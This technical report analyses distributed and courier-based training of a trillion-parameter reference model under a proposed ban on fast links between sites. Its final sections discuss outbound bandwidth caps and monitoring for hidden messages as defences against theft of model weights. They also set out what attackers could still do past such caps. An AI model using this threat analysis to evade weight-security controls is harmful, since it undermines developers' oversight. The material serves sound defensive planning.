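*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, ran reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model over the internet, using machines contributed by volunteers around the world. One training cluster computed every update. The volunteers' machines each held a copy of the weights, generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and sent back the scored answers. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much compute as training on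 them.

The update rule was a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which most work on reasoning models uses. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer is weighted by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, the average is 0.25, so training makes each correct answer more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer less likely with a weight of 0.25. Many versions also divide these weights by the spread of the scores. If the answers to a question are all correct or all wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing, so the team kept generating answers until it had a full batch of questions with mixed results. This adds work for the generating machines but doesn't add to the traffic from sending model weights.

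Generation and training ran at the same time, with the trainer using rollouts from a slightly older copy of the model. Sending 62 GB of new weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. In one of the two main runs, the training cluster needed about 22 minutes for each batch of rollouts, so the transfer added almost no time. At the same speed, sending the reference model's 2 TB would take seven and a half hours.

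### Rollouts and refreshed weights in bytes

A reinforcement learning step takes much longer than the reference run's ten-second pretraining step, because the model has to finish its attempts, called rollouts, first. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 106-billion-parameter successor on a single cluster, with 16 servers for training and 44 for generating rollouts. Each batch had 4,096 rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens, and a step took about 1,500 seconds, which allows about 58 steps a day.

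Four equal sites fit this split well, with one site training and three generating. If the reference model kept the same schedule, at four bytes a token, the traffic would be:

| Flow | Per step | Per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, from all three sites together | at most 1.1 GB | 62 GB | 5.7 Mb/s |
| Refreshed weights, to each site | 2 TB | 115 TB | 10.7 Gb/s |

A refresh is almost 2,000 times as large as the rollouts. Some methods also need the probability that the generating model gave each token, which might double the rollout traffic, but the refresh would still be far larger.

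Rollout traffic can still exceed a very tight bandwidth cap. At 0.5 Mb/s each, the three generating sites could send a total of 1.5 Mb/s, which is enough if rollouts average about a quarter of the maximum length. Stripping the model's reasoning from its output, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, doesn't help here because the trainer computes its update from every token.

### Sending only the weights that changed

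After one step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of a model's weights are unchanged in the 16-bit copy on the machines that generate rollouts. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, attribute this to rounding. The trainer stores weights in 32 bits and changes nearly all of them slightly, but most of these changes disappear in the 16-bit copy, which is too coarse to register a change much smaller than 1/256 of the weight.

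At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, Adam moves a weight by roughly that amount per step. A weight of 0.01 typically needs about ten such steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes, and a weight of 0.6 needs about 650.

The trainer can therefore send a patch containing only the changed 16-bit values and their positions. The receiver overwrites those weights to get an exact copy. Smaller changes aren't lost, because they accumulate in the trainer's 32-bit version until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained 7-billion-parameter models over the public internet, the patches averaged 108 MB, versus 14 GB for the full weights. The same ratio would shrink the reference model's refresh from 2 TB to about 15 GB.

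slime's *Delta Weight Sync*, the documentation of a training framework that uses the same idea between datacenters, gives about 5 GB for a 355-billion-parameter model. That scales to 14 GB for the reference model, in good agreement. But it also says that about 3% of the weights change, and the two figures don't fit together: 3% of 355 billion is over 10 billion values, more than 5 GB even at one byte each. If the 3% is right, the reference patch would be nearer 100 GB.

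Patches also grow when refreshes are rarer. Miahi and Belilovsky found that up to 2% of weights changed over eight steps, and they cite earlier work in which 5–30% changed between widely spaced copies of a model. The benefit therefore depends on the cap:

- **100 Mb/s:** a 15 GB patch takes 20 minutes, less than one step, so the generating sites could receive every update. The full weights would take almost two days.
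- **10 Mb/s:** a one-step patch takes over three hours, or eight steps. A patch that covers eight steps may be twice as large, so the sites would get a refresh about every 16 steps.
- **0.5 Mb/s:** a one-step patch takes nearly three days. By then perhaps 5% of the weights have changed, and a patch for those takes about two weeks.

At the cap that makes theft of the weights take a year, a courier with the full model is therefore faster than a patch.

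### Sending an adapter instead of the model

The developer can also limit what changes in the first place. With a low-rank adapter, the original weight matrix W stays frozen and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the model adds to it:

W + ABᵀ

Training a rank-r adapter instead of a full matrix with m rows and n columns reduces the number of trained values from mn to r(m + n) (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*). For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 1/512 as many values as the matrix. If all of the reference model's weights were in matrices of this size, the adapter would take up 3.9 GB.

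Couriers would deliver the full model once, and later updates would send only the adapter over the network. Unlike a patch, the adapter stays the same size however long the sites wait between refreshes. At 0.5 Mb/s, a rank-8 adapter takes 17 hours to send, a rank-4 adapter just under nine and a rank-1 adapter about two. An adapter of rank 4 or below would arrive sooner than the 9.5-hour courier even under the tightest cap.

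The saving may be smaller in practice, because a mixture-of-experts model has many smaller matrices, and an adapter is larger relative to a smaller matrix. A low rank also restricts what the model can learn. Before relying on an adapter, the developer should train a smaller model with and without one at a single site and compare the results.

### How old the rollouts can be

Refreshing the weights less often requires no extra engineering, but it makes the rollouts stale. The model then trains on mistakes it may no longer make and has no examples of its newer ones.

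Reinforcement learning can tolerate slightly stale rollouts, which are generated with older weights. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues delayed rollouts by up to four batches and got the same rewards as without a delay. In their main runs they used rollouts two batches old and made eight updates from each batch, so the 32-billion-parameter model learned from rollouts 16 to 23 updates behind. Other developers set stricter limits. Senghaas and colleagues allow up to eight steps, and *Motif 3* (2026), which describes separate runs for specialist models, allows one. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that allowing older rollouts slows early training.

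How much is too much depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using plain GRPO without any correction for staleness. They refreshed the generating machines every 8, 16 or 32 updates and watched for collapse, a sudden and severe drop in reward. Both models gave the same results:

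| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 160 | stable |
| 32 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 160 | collapse at 320 |

Stability depends on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs stayed stable up to a product of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the interval doubles, the learning rate has to halve. Lowering it by less only postpones the collapse, and reward can rise for a long time beforehand, so rising reward doesn't show that a run is stable.

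A model can therefore safely move only a certain distance between refreshes, however many updates it takes to get there, so the number of refreshes limits how much it can learn. One of Song and colleagues' longer runs is encouraging for a daily courier. The 3-billion-parameter model, refreshed every 32 updates at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing, and its score on new problems levelled off near 50%. That took only 44 refreshes, about half the number a daily courier would provide in 90 days. But it was a small model learning one subject, whereas INTELLECT-3 was still improving on several benchmarks when its training stopped.

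The exact limit won't apply to other set-ups. Miahi and Belilovsky trained stably with eight updates between refreshes at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying those two numbers gives about nine times Song and colleagues' limit. Miahi and Belilovsky's version of GRPO differed in several ways, including how it limits each update.

### Corrections for stale rollouts

The standard correction is importance weighting. The trainer weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If the generating model gave a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 20%, the token gets a weight of 2.

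Weighting whole rollouts makes updates noisy because the per-token ratios multiply. If each token is just 1% more likely under the current model than under the model that generated it, a 1,000-token rollout gets a weight of about 21,000 and dominates the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that limiting the weights controls this noise but can bias the update.

In practice, developers weight tokens individually and limit the ratios. *Motif 3* keeps them between 0.2 and 5. Senghaas and colleagues ignore any token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. They found this critical even for fresh rollouts, because training and generating software can compute different probabilities from identical weights. In their early tests at a delay of eight steps, training collapsed with GSPO, a popular update rule, but not with the rule they were using at the time.

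Standard GRPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one in good answers, but not when an unlikely token becomes more likely in a bad answer, so a single bad answer can produce a huge update. Jaghouar and colleagues capped the ratio in that case at 4, which made training much more stable, although their larger models still tended to become unstable later on. *Stale but Stable* (2026) adapts the limit to the age of the rollouts and reports that this works better than a fixed limit when rollouts are very stale.

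These corrections make moderate delays safer. They can't supply what old rollouts lack, which is examples of how the current model behaves.

### Exchanging scores instead of weights

Evolution strategies need neither refreshes nor rollouts to cross between sites. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model, lets each attempt some tasks, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well. It belongs to the same family as the zeroth-order method described earlier, and it uses the same trick of regenerating random numbers from a shared seed. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, describe a version that spreads easily over several sites:

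1. All sites start with the same weights, θ, and the same list of N seeds.
2. Each site takes its share of the seeds. From each one it generates random noise ε, one number per weight, and adds a small multiple of it to θ.
3. The altered model attempts the tasks, and the site records its score and removes the noise.
4. The sites exchange their scores and rescale them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
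5. Every site regenerates all the noise and applies θ ← θ + α(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)/N, where Z is a rescaled score and α is the learning rate.

Suppose three copies score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which rescale to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and their noise for one weight was −0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each rescaled score by its noise and averaging the products gives 0.53, so the weight rises. The average is positive because the best copy had raised the weight and the worst had lowered it.

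With 30 copies and four bytes per score, each step requires 120 bytes of traffic. Sarkar and colleagues have used over a million copies. At that scale, each of four sites would send about a megabyte per step, which takes 17 seconds at 0.5 Mb/s. The sites could therefore synchronize at every step even under the tightest cap, without stale rollouts or any couriers after the initial delivery.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method, with 30 copies, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage solved and, for reinforcement learning, the best result from GRPO or PPO, an older method:

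| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

These margins are large, but they come from one narrow puzzle. Sarkar and colleagues claim only that their version is competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. Their main contribution is speed. They build the noise from low-rank matrices, like the adapters above, so many altered copies can run together on the same chips at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary generation.

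The main weakness is noise in the updates. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that for a matrix of m by n weights and N copies of the model, the squared error of the estimated gradient is about mn/N times the squared length of the true gradient. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that ratio is still about 17 with a million copies. The method presumably works on pretrained models because their scores depend on relatively few directions, as Malladi and colleagues argued for fine-tuning.

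Kaya and Hashemi also halved the number of tests per alteration. Sarkar and colleagues test each alteration twice, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi test it once and compare each copy with the average of the others. In the same running time, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K by 7.9 percentage points. That is the largest model they tested, and the reference model is about 70 times larger. A developer with a tight cap has good reason to try evolution strategies on a model of intermediate size, but not yet to plan a whole run around them.

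### Testing the SL5 draft's daily exchange

Thiergart and colleagues speculate about a daily exchange by courier, which would happen 90 times in the reference run. A single cluster on INTELLECT-3's schedule would refresh its generating machines about 5,200 times over the same run. Whether 90 exchanges are enough depends on how the developer arranges the sites.

If one site trains and the other three generate rollouts, daily weight refreshes work poorly because the rollouts come from old weights. New weights are 9.5 hours old when they arrive, and the generating sites use them for another 24 hours. Even if the rollouts return immediately over a capped link, they are 23 to 80 steps old, about three to ten times Senghaas and colleagues' limit. If the courier also carries the rollouts back and the trainer uses them over the following day, they are 100 to 160 steps old.

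The trainer could make fewer, larger updates. At INTELLECT-3's rate, three sites would produce about 236,000 rollouts a day, enough for eight updates of nearly 30,000 rollouts each. If the text returned over a link, the rollouts would be only 3 to 11 updates old. The run would have 720 updates instead of 5,200, but each would be much less noisy, which may be a reasonable trade.

The draft's wording suggests a different arrangement, in which every site both generates and trains, and couriers carry only the updates. Each site can then refresh its own generating machines over its fast internal network, so its rollouts stay fresh. Replicas still drift apart between exchanges, but reinforcement learning has a large advantage because a day contains only 58 of its steps, rather than 8,640. DiLoCo has worked well in pretraining with intervals of that many steps. Reinforcement learning also uses low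 learning rates, which should slow the drift. Senghaas and colleagues used 1/50 of the rate from their first stage of fine-tuning.

Nobody seems to have tested reinforcement learning with 58 steps between exchanges and fresh rollouts at every site. Miahi and Belilovsky ran the closest experiment, using DiLoCo with four trainers on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In most cases they came close to ordinary data parallelism, but the longest intervals they could keep stable were four to eight steps. They attribute this limit to older rollouts, since their generating machines all used the shared model from the last exchange and longer intervals made it more out of date. A developer could run the 58-step test on one cluster by giving each of four trainers its own generating machines.

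Each site could instead train its own specialist for weeks and merge it with the others later. Morrison and colleagues provide some evidence from 7-billion-parameter models that merging preserves the gains from reinforcement learning. In mathematics, their specialist scored 41.9 before reinforcement learning and 55.8 after, and the merged model scored 56.2. The corresponding scores for code were 49.3, 50.4 and 49.9.

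Specialists are the safer choice when the tasks divide naturally into subjects, because a late or failed delivery does no damage and each site still ends up with a useful model. Daily averaging makes more sense when the developer wants all four sites to work on the same skill. It should also become easier as tasks get longer. If a step took four hours because the projects were larger, a day would contain only six steps, which is within the range that Miahi and Belilovsky have shown to work on small models.

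## Choosing between one large site and several isolated ones

Joint training over couriers or capped links usually loses some time or quality. A developer with several sites therefore has to choose between training on all of them at once and training only at the largest while the others do different work.

### The break-even rule

Take M equal sites, and let η be the efficiency of joint training, meaning the effective compute of the joint run divided by that of one pooled cluster with the same chips. (In earlier formulas η was a learning rate.) This efficiency covers every loss, from idle chips to stale updates. The joint run is worth M × η sites, so it beats one site alone only if

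M × η > 1

With four equal sites, η has to exceed 0.25. If the sites differ in size, η has to exceed the largest site's share of the total.

The scaling curves of Charles and colleagues convert effective compute into loss. On those curves, doubling the compute lowers the loss by a little over 3%. For the four sites of the reference run, this gives:

| η | Worth, in sites | Loss compared with one site alone | Loss compared with one pooled cluster |
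|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +1.1% | +8.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | same | +6.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | −2.2% | +4.5% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | −4.1% | +2.5% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | −5.4% | +1.1% |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | −6.4% | same |

The percentages are probably too large for a trillion-parameter model. The curves come from models of at most 10 billion parameters and leave out the lower limit that loss approaches as models grow.

### What efficiency a courier might achieve

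Nobody has measured η for a daily courier, but smaller experiments allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues as a 1.5-fold loss of training compute when going from one replica to eight. The same trend implies a 1.3-fold loss for four replicas, or an η of about 0.76. Rahman's formula lowers η by another fifth, to about 0.6, when replicas exchange only once a day.

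That figure is optimistic. In the 150-million-parameter test by Khaled and colleagues, with 2,000 steps between exchanges, four replicas were equivalent to about 1.7 sites with the best outer optimizer (an η of 0.44) and to less than one site with the standard DiLoCo settings. For pretraining with a daily courier, an η of 0.2 to 0.6 therefore seems fair, and the low end of that range is below break-even.

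In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model on three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart, with 100 steps between exchanges. The model reached a perplexity of 34.7, worse than the 28.2 reached after the same number of steps at one facility. A two-site version reached 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, while the single-facility run took under six. Training at that facility alone would have been the better choice for anyone who could have had exclusive use of it.

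The result is weaker evidence about large, matched sites. The supercomputers had different chips, and in some rounds the fast site had to wait for the slow one. Raising the learning rate also improved the single-site result to 24.5, so the original settings were far from the best. Palanciyan and colleagues call cross-site training "operational rather than competitive". They value it as a way to combine small allocations of computer time into a total that no single facility would have granted.

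The better result comes from Core Automation, which trained a model of roughly 32 billion parameters at sites in the United States and Asia. In *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, Lorica (2026) writes that the company reported slightly better results than its baseline. But its link ran at 25 Gb/s, 50,000 times the bandwidth cap that would make stealing the reference model take a year.

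Import AI (2025) reports that a 107-billion-parameter model trained with DiLoCoX over connections limited to 1 Gb/s reached a loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. Both models were probably far from fully trained, according to the same source, so the gap can't be converted into a useful value of η.

### What the other sites could do instead

The break-even rule treats the other three sites as idle if they don't join the run, which they wouldn't be. Let v be the value of a day of other work at a site, relative to a day of the main run. Joint training is then worthwhile only if

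η > (1 + (M − 1) × v) / M

For four sites, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.44 if v is a quarter, and to 0.63 if v is a half. That is already above the range for a daily courier. Joint training looks even worse than these thresholds suggest, because the formula assumes that value rises in proportion to compute, but the fourth site improves the loss less than the second did.

AI developers do a great deal of computing besides the final training runs behind released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Most of this work divides easily among isolated sites, because a typical experiment needs only a small part of one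 site.

Serving customers takes up much of the remaining compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on serving, based on Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

A developer can also keep the run at one site and train for longer. In 270 days, one site does as much as four sites do in 90 days at an η of 0.75, with no risk to quality, but the run takes six months longer. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, after which extending them further would no longer be a practical option.

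### How large single sites are

The rule against fast links only matters to a developer whose run is too big for one site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists these as the largest in November 2026, by the power available to their computing equipment:

| Site | Now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
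| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | 824 MW | not in the top five |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | not in the top three | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (for OpenAI) | not in the top three | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | not in the top three | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. About four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

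To compare sites with different chips, analysts count H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Colossus 2 is the largest site by this measure, and Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million in July 2026. The highest projection for January 2028 is 3.7 million, at Hyperion. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

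The reference run is small by comparison. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights on each token needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At 30% of peak speed, about 26,000 H100-equivalents could finish the run in 90 days using 8-bit arithmetic, or 52,000 using 16-bit. Colossus 2 could do more than 20 such runs at once, so a developer with a campus of this size has no reason to split the reference run. Whether to split becomes a question for developers with much smaller sites, or for far larger runs.

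The largest runs will be much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published before Colossus 2 reached its present size, said that the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Of the sites in Epoch's projections for the end of 2027 and the start of 2028, only four have around that many or more: Hyperion; a site in Cedar Rapids with no named user; Google's Goodnight site; and OpenAI's Stargate UAE. The last two are projected to have 2 million each.

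The definition of a site also matters. Epoch AI groups buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them, while the SL5 draft requires a single physical facility. It is unclear whether Meta's Prometheus counts as one site, because Lorica describes its network as spanning more than 100 kilometres. If the rule treated each part as a separate facility, Meta's largest site would be much smaller than the published figures suggest.

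### Whether a final run fits

The table compares each developer's total compute at the end of 2025 with the largest site it used at about that time. The totals come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and are uncertain. Google DeepMind's total, for example, could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6.

| Developer | Total, in H100-equivalents | Largest site | Share of total |
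|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 (shared with Microsoft) | at most 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | New Albany, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | Prometheus, 410,000 (January 2026) | 41% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Colossus 1 or 2, 280,000 each | 46% |

By the break-even rule for unequal sites, Anthropic would have needed an η above 0.39 for joint training to beat New Carlisle alone, even if it had added every other chip it used. For Google, the threshold would have been only 0.13.

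If OpenAI still spends about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs, and research is half of its total compute, final runs take roughly 5% of a year's compute. Doing all of that in a single 90-day run would take about 20% of its chips. Such a run would have fitted easily at Anthropic's, Meta's or SpaceXAI's largest site, barely at OpenAI's, and not at Google's.

This calculation mixes figures from 2024 and 2025 and applies OpenAI's proportions to every company. It also treats a year's final training runs as one, so the largest single run was probably smaller. Google's position may be better than it looks, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Still, it makes sense that Google, with many medium-sized sites, has done the most to train across them, and a ban on links between sites would affect Google first.

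The largest training runs will probably become harder to fit in a single site. Doubling every seven months, the largest site grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Longer runs have made up the difference so far, with their duration growing about 1.4-fold a year. Once runs reach nine months, developers will have to get the whole increase in compute from chips, and runs will start to outgrow single sites.

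### What a ban would remove

With fast links, a 10-gigawatt training run could be split among sites beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, according to a plan by Epoch AI. Each plant has 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs and carry out 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, which Epoch estimates is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

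The model in this plan has 72 trillion parameters and completes a training step about every five seconds. The sites form a ring, with neighbouring sites connected by links of 6 petabits a second in both directions, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The gradients take about 220 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Even if training paused each time, the run would take only about five days longer than at one site.

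The network is cheap compared with the datacenters it connects. Epoch estimates $290 million for 4,800 kilometres of fibre and $120 million for switches, compared with $90 billion to build the datacenters and $150 billion for the servers. Developers therefore save almost nothing by doing without high-bandwidth links, and a ban on the links would take away a cheap way around limits on local power.

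Under a ban, the developer would compare the 23 sites with the largest single campus it could get. Epoch's construction budget implies about 7.5 gigawatts for the computing equipment across the 23 sites, and Fairwater Wisconsin is due to have 30% of that in 2028. To beat that campus, the sites would need an η above 0.3 while exchanging data by courier. Extending the trend for extra replicas to 23 sites gives an η of 0.54, which Rahman's penalty for a daily exchange reduces to a little over 0.4. That margin is small for a method untested at such intervals, and the developer would still have to build and guard 23 enclaves.

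### How far training over the internet lags

Projects that pool computers over the internet already train models without fast links. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. Their training compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates held, these projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

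Epoch doesn't expect them to, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. It compares them with the largest volunteer computing project and with the Bitcoin network, and concludes that they could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

A developer with four isolated campuses already has the chips, so this obstacle doesn't apply. The thousandfold gap still matters because the methods are largely unproven at the scale the developer needs. Epoch is optimistic that they will work in much larger runs, with some loss of quality, but it assumes connections of at least tens of megabits a second.

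### The methods compared

The next table shows the evidence for each main family of methods on the connections a developer might have. "Demonstrated" means someone has trained a language model of any size with communication that scarce. "Extrapolated" means the evidence comes from easier conditions, and "untested" means no published experiment comes close.

| Method | Capped link | Daily courier | Weekly courier | No contact |
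|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging replicas in pretraining | Demonstrated at 127 Mb/s and above | Extrapolated from 2,000 steps | Untested | Fails, in small tests |
| The same, with compressed updates | Demonstrated, reportedly at 110 Mb/s | Extrapolated, with little to gain | Untested | Not applicable |
| The same, training while updates travel | Demonstrated at 500 Mb/s and above | Extrapolated from 1,000 steps | Untested | Not applicable |
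| Specialists from a shared model, joined later | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts from other sites | Demonstrated at 590 Mb/s | Extrapolated | Untested | Not possible |
| Reinforcement learning at every site, updates averaged | Demonstrated with 4 to 8 steps between exchanges | Extrapolated to 58 steps | Untested | Not applicable |
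| Evolution strategies | Extrapolated from single clusters | Untested | Untested | Not possible |

The first column looks better than it is because every speed in it is at least 200 times the 0.5 Mb/s cap at which stealing the reference model would take a year. Under that cap, only specialists and perhaps evolution strategies remain options.

Joining specialists is the only method that works in all four situations, but it needs a good shared model to start from, and controlled tests go only up to 7 billion parameters. This suggests pretraining at the developer's largest site while using the others for experiments and serving, then sending the pretrained model to several sites for specialised reinforcement learning. Averaging during pretraining makes sense only if no single site is big enough and the developer has first tested the averaging interval on a smaller model.

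### Building larger campuses

Developers can also respond to a ban by building bigger sites. Epoch AI reports that the largest datacenters go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a developer that started in 2026 could have one ready by the time the SL5 Task Force wants level 5 to be available.

Power is the main limit on the size of a single site. Epoch AI quotes the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, as saying that some places could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Even the highest-capacity US transmission lines carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt campus would need new lines or its own power plants.

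Many developers now plan to generate the power themselves. When Epoch wrote its study, it knew of no AI datacenter that planned to get more than a gigawatt from outside the grid. A year or so later, Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest proposals of the first half of 2026 relied entirely on off-grid power. These projects may not all be built, and big gas turbines have brought developers into conflict with their neighbours. Lorica describes two unresolved lawsuits against xAI, one over turbines that allegedly had no permit and another over noise and vibration.

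Opposition can also stop new sites before construction starts. Lorica reports that Texas's incoming governor has pledged to pause approvals of new datacenters. Such decisions would matter more under a ban on links, because a developer that lost permission for its one large campus could no longer replace it with several smaller ones elsewhere.

Smaller sites have trouble with the grid too. In a simulation of San Francisco, two AI sites with a combined demand of 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. A new rule in parts of the eastern United States counts related facilities within a mile of each other as one once they reach 50 megawatts.

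Without a ban, the industry seems to be heading toward more links. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join datacenters in different regions. An SL5 developer would give up an option that its competitors are investing in.

### The effect on the pace of frontier training

A ban delays frontier training by reducing the effective compute of the largest runs. If that compute normally grows fourfold a year, a run with half as much is six months behind, and one with a quarter as much is a year behind. The estimates below assume this growth rate, equally sized sites, and a developer that always chooses the better of joint training and training at one site alone.

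For pretraining, the best case is an η of 0.6 for four sites, as derived above, and 0.7 for two, by the same method. The worst case is using one site alone. For reinforcement learning, the assumed η is 0.5 to 0.9. A day of reinforcement learning has about 58 steps, and pretraining tests with 50 to 125 steps between exchanges correspond to an η of roughly 0.65 to 0.8. The range assumed for reinforcement learning is wider to allow for the lack of direct tests.

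| Sites the run would use without a ban | Delay in pretraining | Delay in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One | none | none |
| Two | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Four | 4 to 12 months | 1 to 6 months |

The first row probably describes most frontier developers until about 2028, if they finish their planned campuses. Google may belong in another row until it has a much larger site. A reasonable overall estimate of the delay over the next two years is zero to six months for pretraining and zero to three months for reinforcement learning. For a developer with one of the largest campuses, the most likely delay is zero.

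After that, the delay would probably grow. If runs need four to five times as many chips each year and the largest site grows only 3.3-fold, a developer confined to one site falls another two to three months behind every year. Slower growth in overall computing capacity would also lengthen the delays. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in new AI computing capacity worldwide at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold shortfall takes 18 months to make up instead of 12.

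These figures are for training compute. The delay in what models can do should be shorter, because developers also improve their models by finding better methods, and they can run the experiments needed for that at any site. The estimates apply to a developer that adopts the rule for its own security. If governments cap links to slow training, they would presumably restrict large campuses too, and the delays could be much longer.

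## Whether cutting the links protects the model weights

Model weights are harder to steal because they are so large. The reference model's weights take up 2 TB, while the text it produces takes a few bytes per word. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the building without blocking the model's output, and even a thief who has broken every other defence has to wait for the weights to transfer. A fibre link fast enough for ordinary data parallelism would remove this protection, because it could carry the whole model out in ten seconds.

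### How an outbound cap limits theft

The SL5 draft makes this idea a requirement in control SC-7(10), its cap on weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues also want the developer to monitor traffic and look for hidden messages, but the cap has to work even if an attacker gets past the monitoring. Each developer sets its own cap, based on the model's size and the attackers it expects, so that theft is "infeasible within acceptable time scales". The developer also has to test the defence at intervals it chooses.

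Ryan Greenblatt had earlier worked out a similar scheme for companies that sell access to their models, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Greenblatt estimates that the lifetime output of a developer's best model will probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and perhaps no larger. If customers wanted much more output than that, the developer would do better to spend more on training a better model.

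Greenblatt also suggests compressing the output. A weaker model, whose theft the developer could accept, runs both inside and outside the protected area. Both copies predict the same next token, so the inner datacenter only has to send corrections. In an optimistic case this takes 0.1 bits per token, compared with 32 bits for a token stored as four bytes of text.

Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave the scheme about a 25% chance of stopping, at fairly low cost, all theft short of a physical break-in. He thought compressing and limiting uploads had about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

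Even with a perfect cap, attackers who control the servers can use the model where it is, without taking the weights. Small secrets, including encryption keys and training code, can also get out. In a separate report, RAND considers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

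### Calibrating the cap

The cap of about 0.5 Mb/s for the reference model comes from dividing the size of its weights by the year that theft should take:

16 trillion bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 507 kilobits per second (kb/s)

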